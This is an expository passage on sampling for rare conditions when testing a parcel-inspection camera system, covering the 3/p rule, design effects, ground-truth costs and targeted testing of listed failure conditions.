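If a condition occurs in 1% of cases, a random sample of 300 cases has a 95% chance of including it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). More generally, for a condition that occurs with frequency p, about 3/p cases are enough for a 95% chance. The reflective tape would probably appear in a sample of 300, even if no one had heard of it.

A sample of 300 contains only three taped parcels on average, which is too few to measure accuracy on them. The company would need about 20,000 random cases to get 200. Failing on every taped parcel would lower overall accuracy by at most one point, so somebody has to look at the individual mistakes and notice that several of the boxes are shiny. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred parcels from one week in June can't include snow, so the company has to spread the sample over the whole period of use. When conditions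 come in runs, the sample also gives less information than its size suggests, a loss known as the design effect.

Sampling also comes late. The company can't begin until it has installed the cameras, and by then it has paid for the collection, the labels and the training. The company also needs correct answers, which are easy to get for a box that an inspector can pick up, but much harder for a suspicious video whose source nobody can trace or a patient whose illness will only become clear in a year.

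For very rare conditions, a list works better. If a lamp fails over one parcel in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 random labels for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which would take five years at 500 labels a month. An electrician who knows that lamps fail could switch one off and photograph 50 boxes in an afternoon. If a condition is both rare and missing from everyone's list, the company will probably learn of it from a mistake, so staff and customers need an easy way to report mistakes. Their reports can't give an error rate, because people report some mistakes more readily than others, but the company can add each new condition to the list and test it on purpose.
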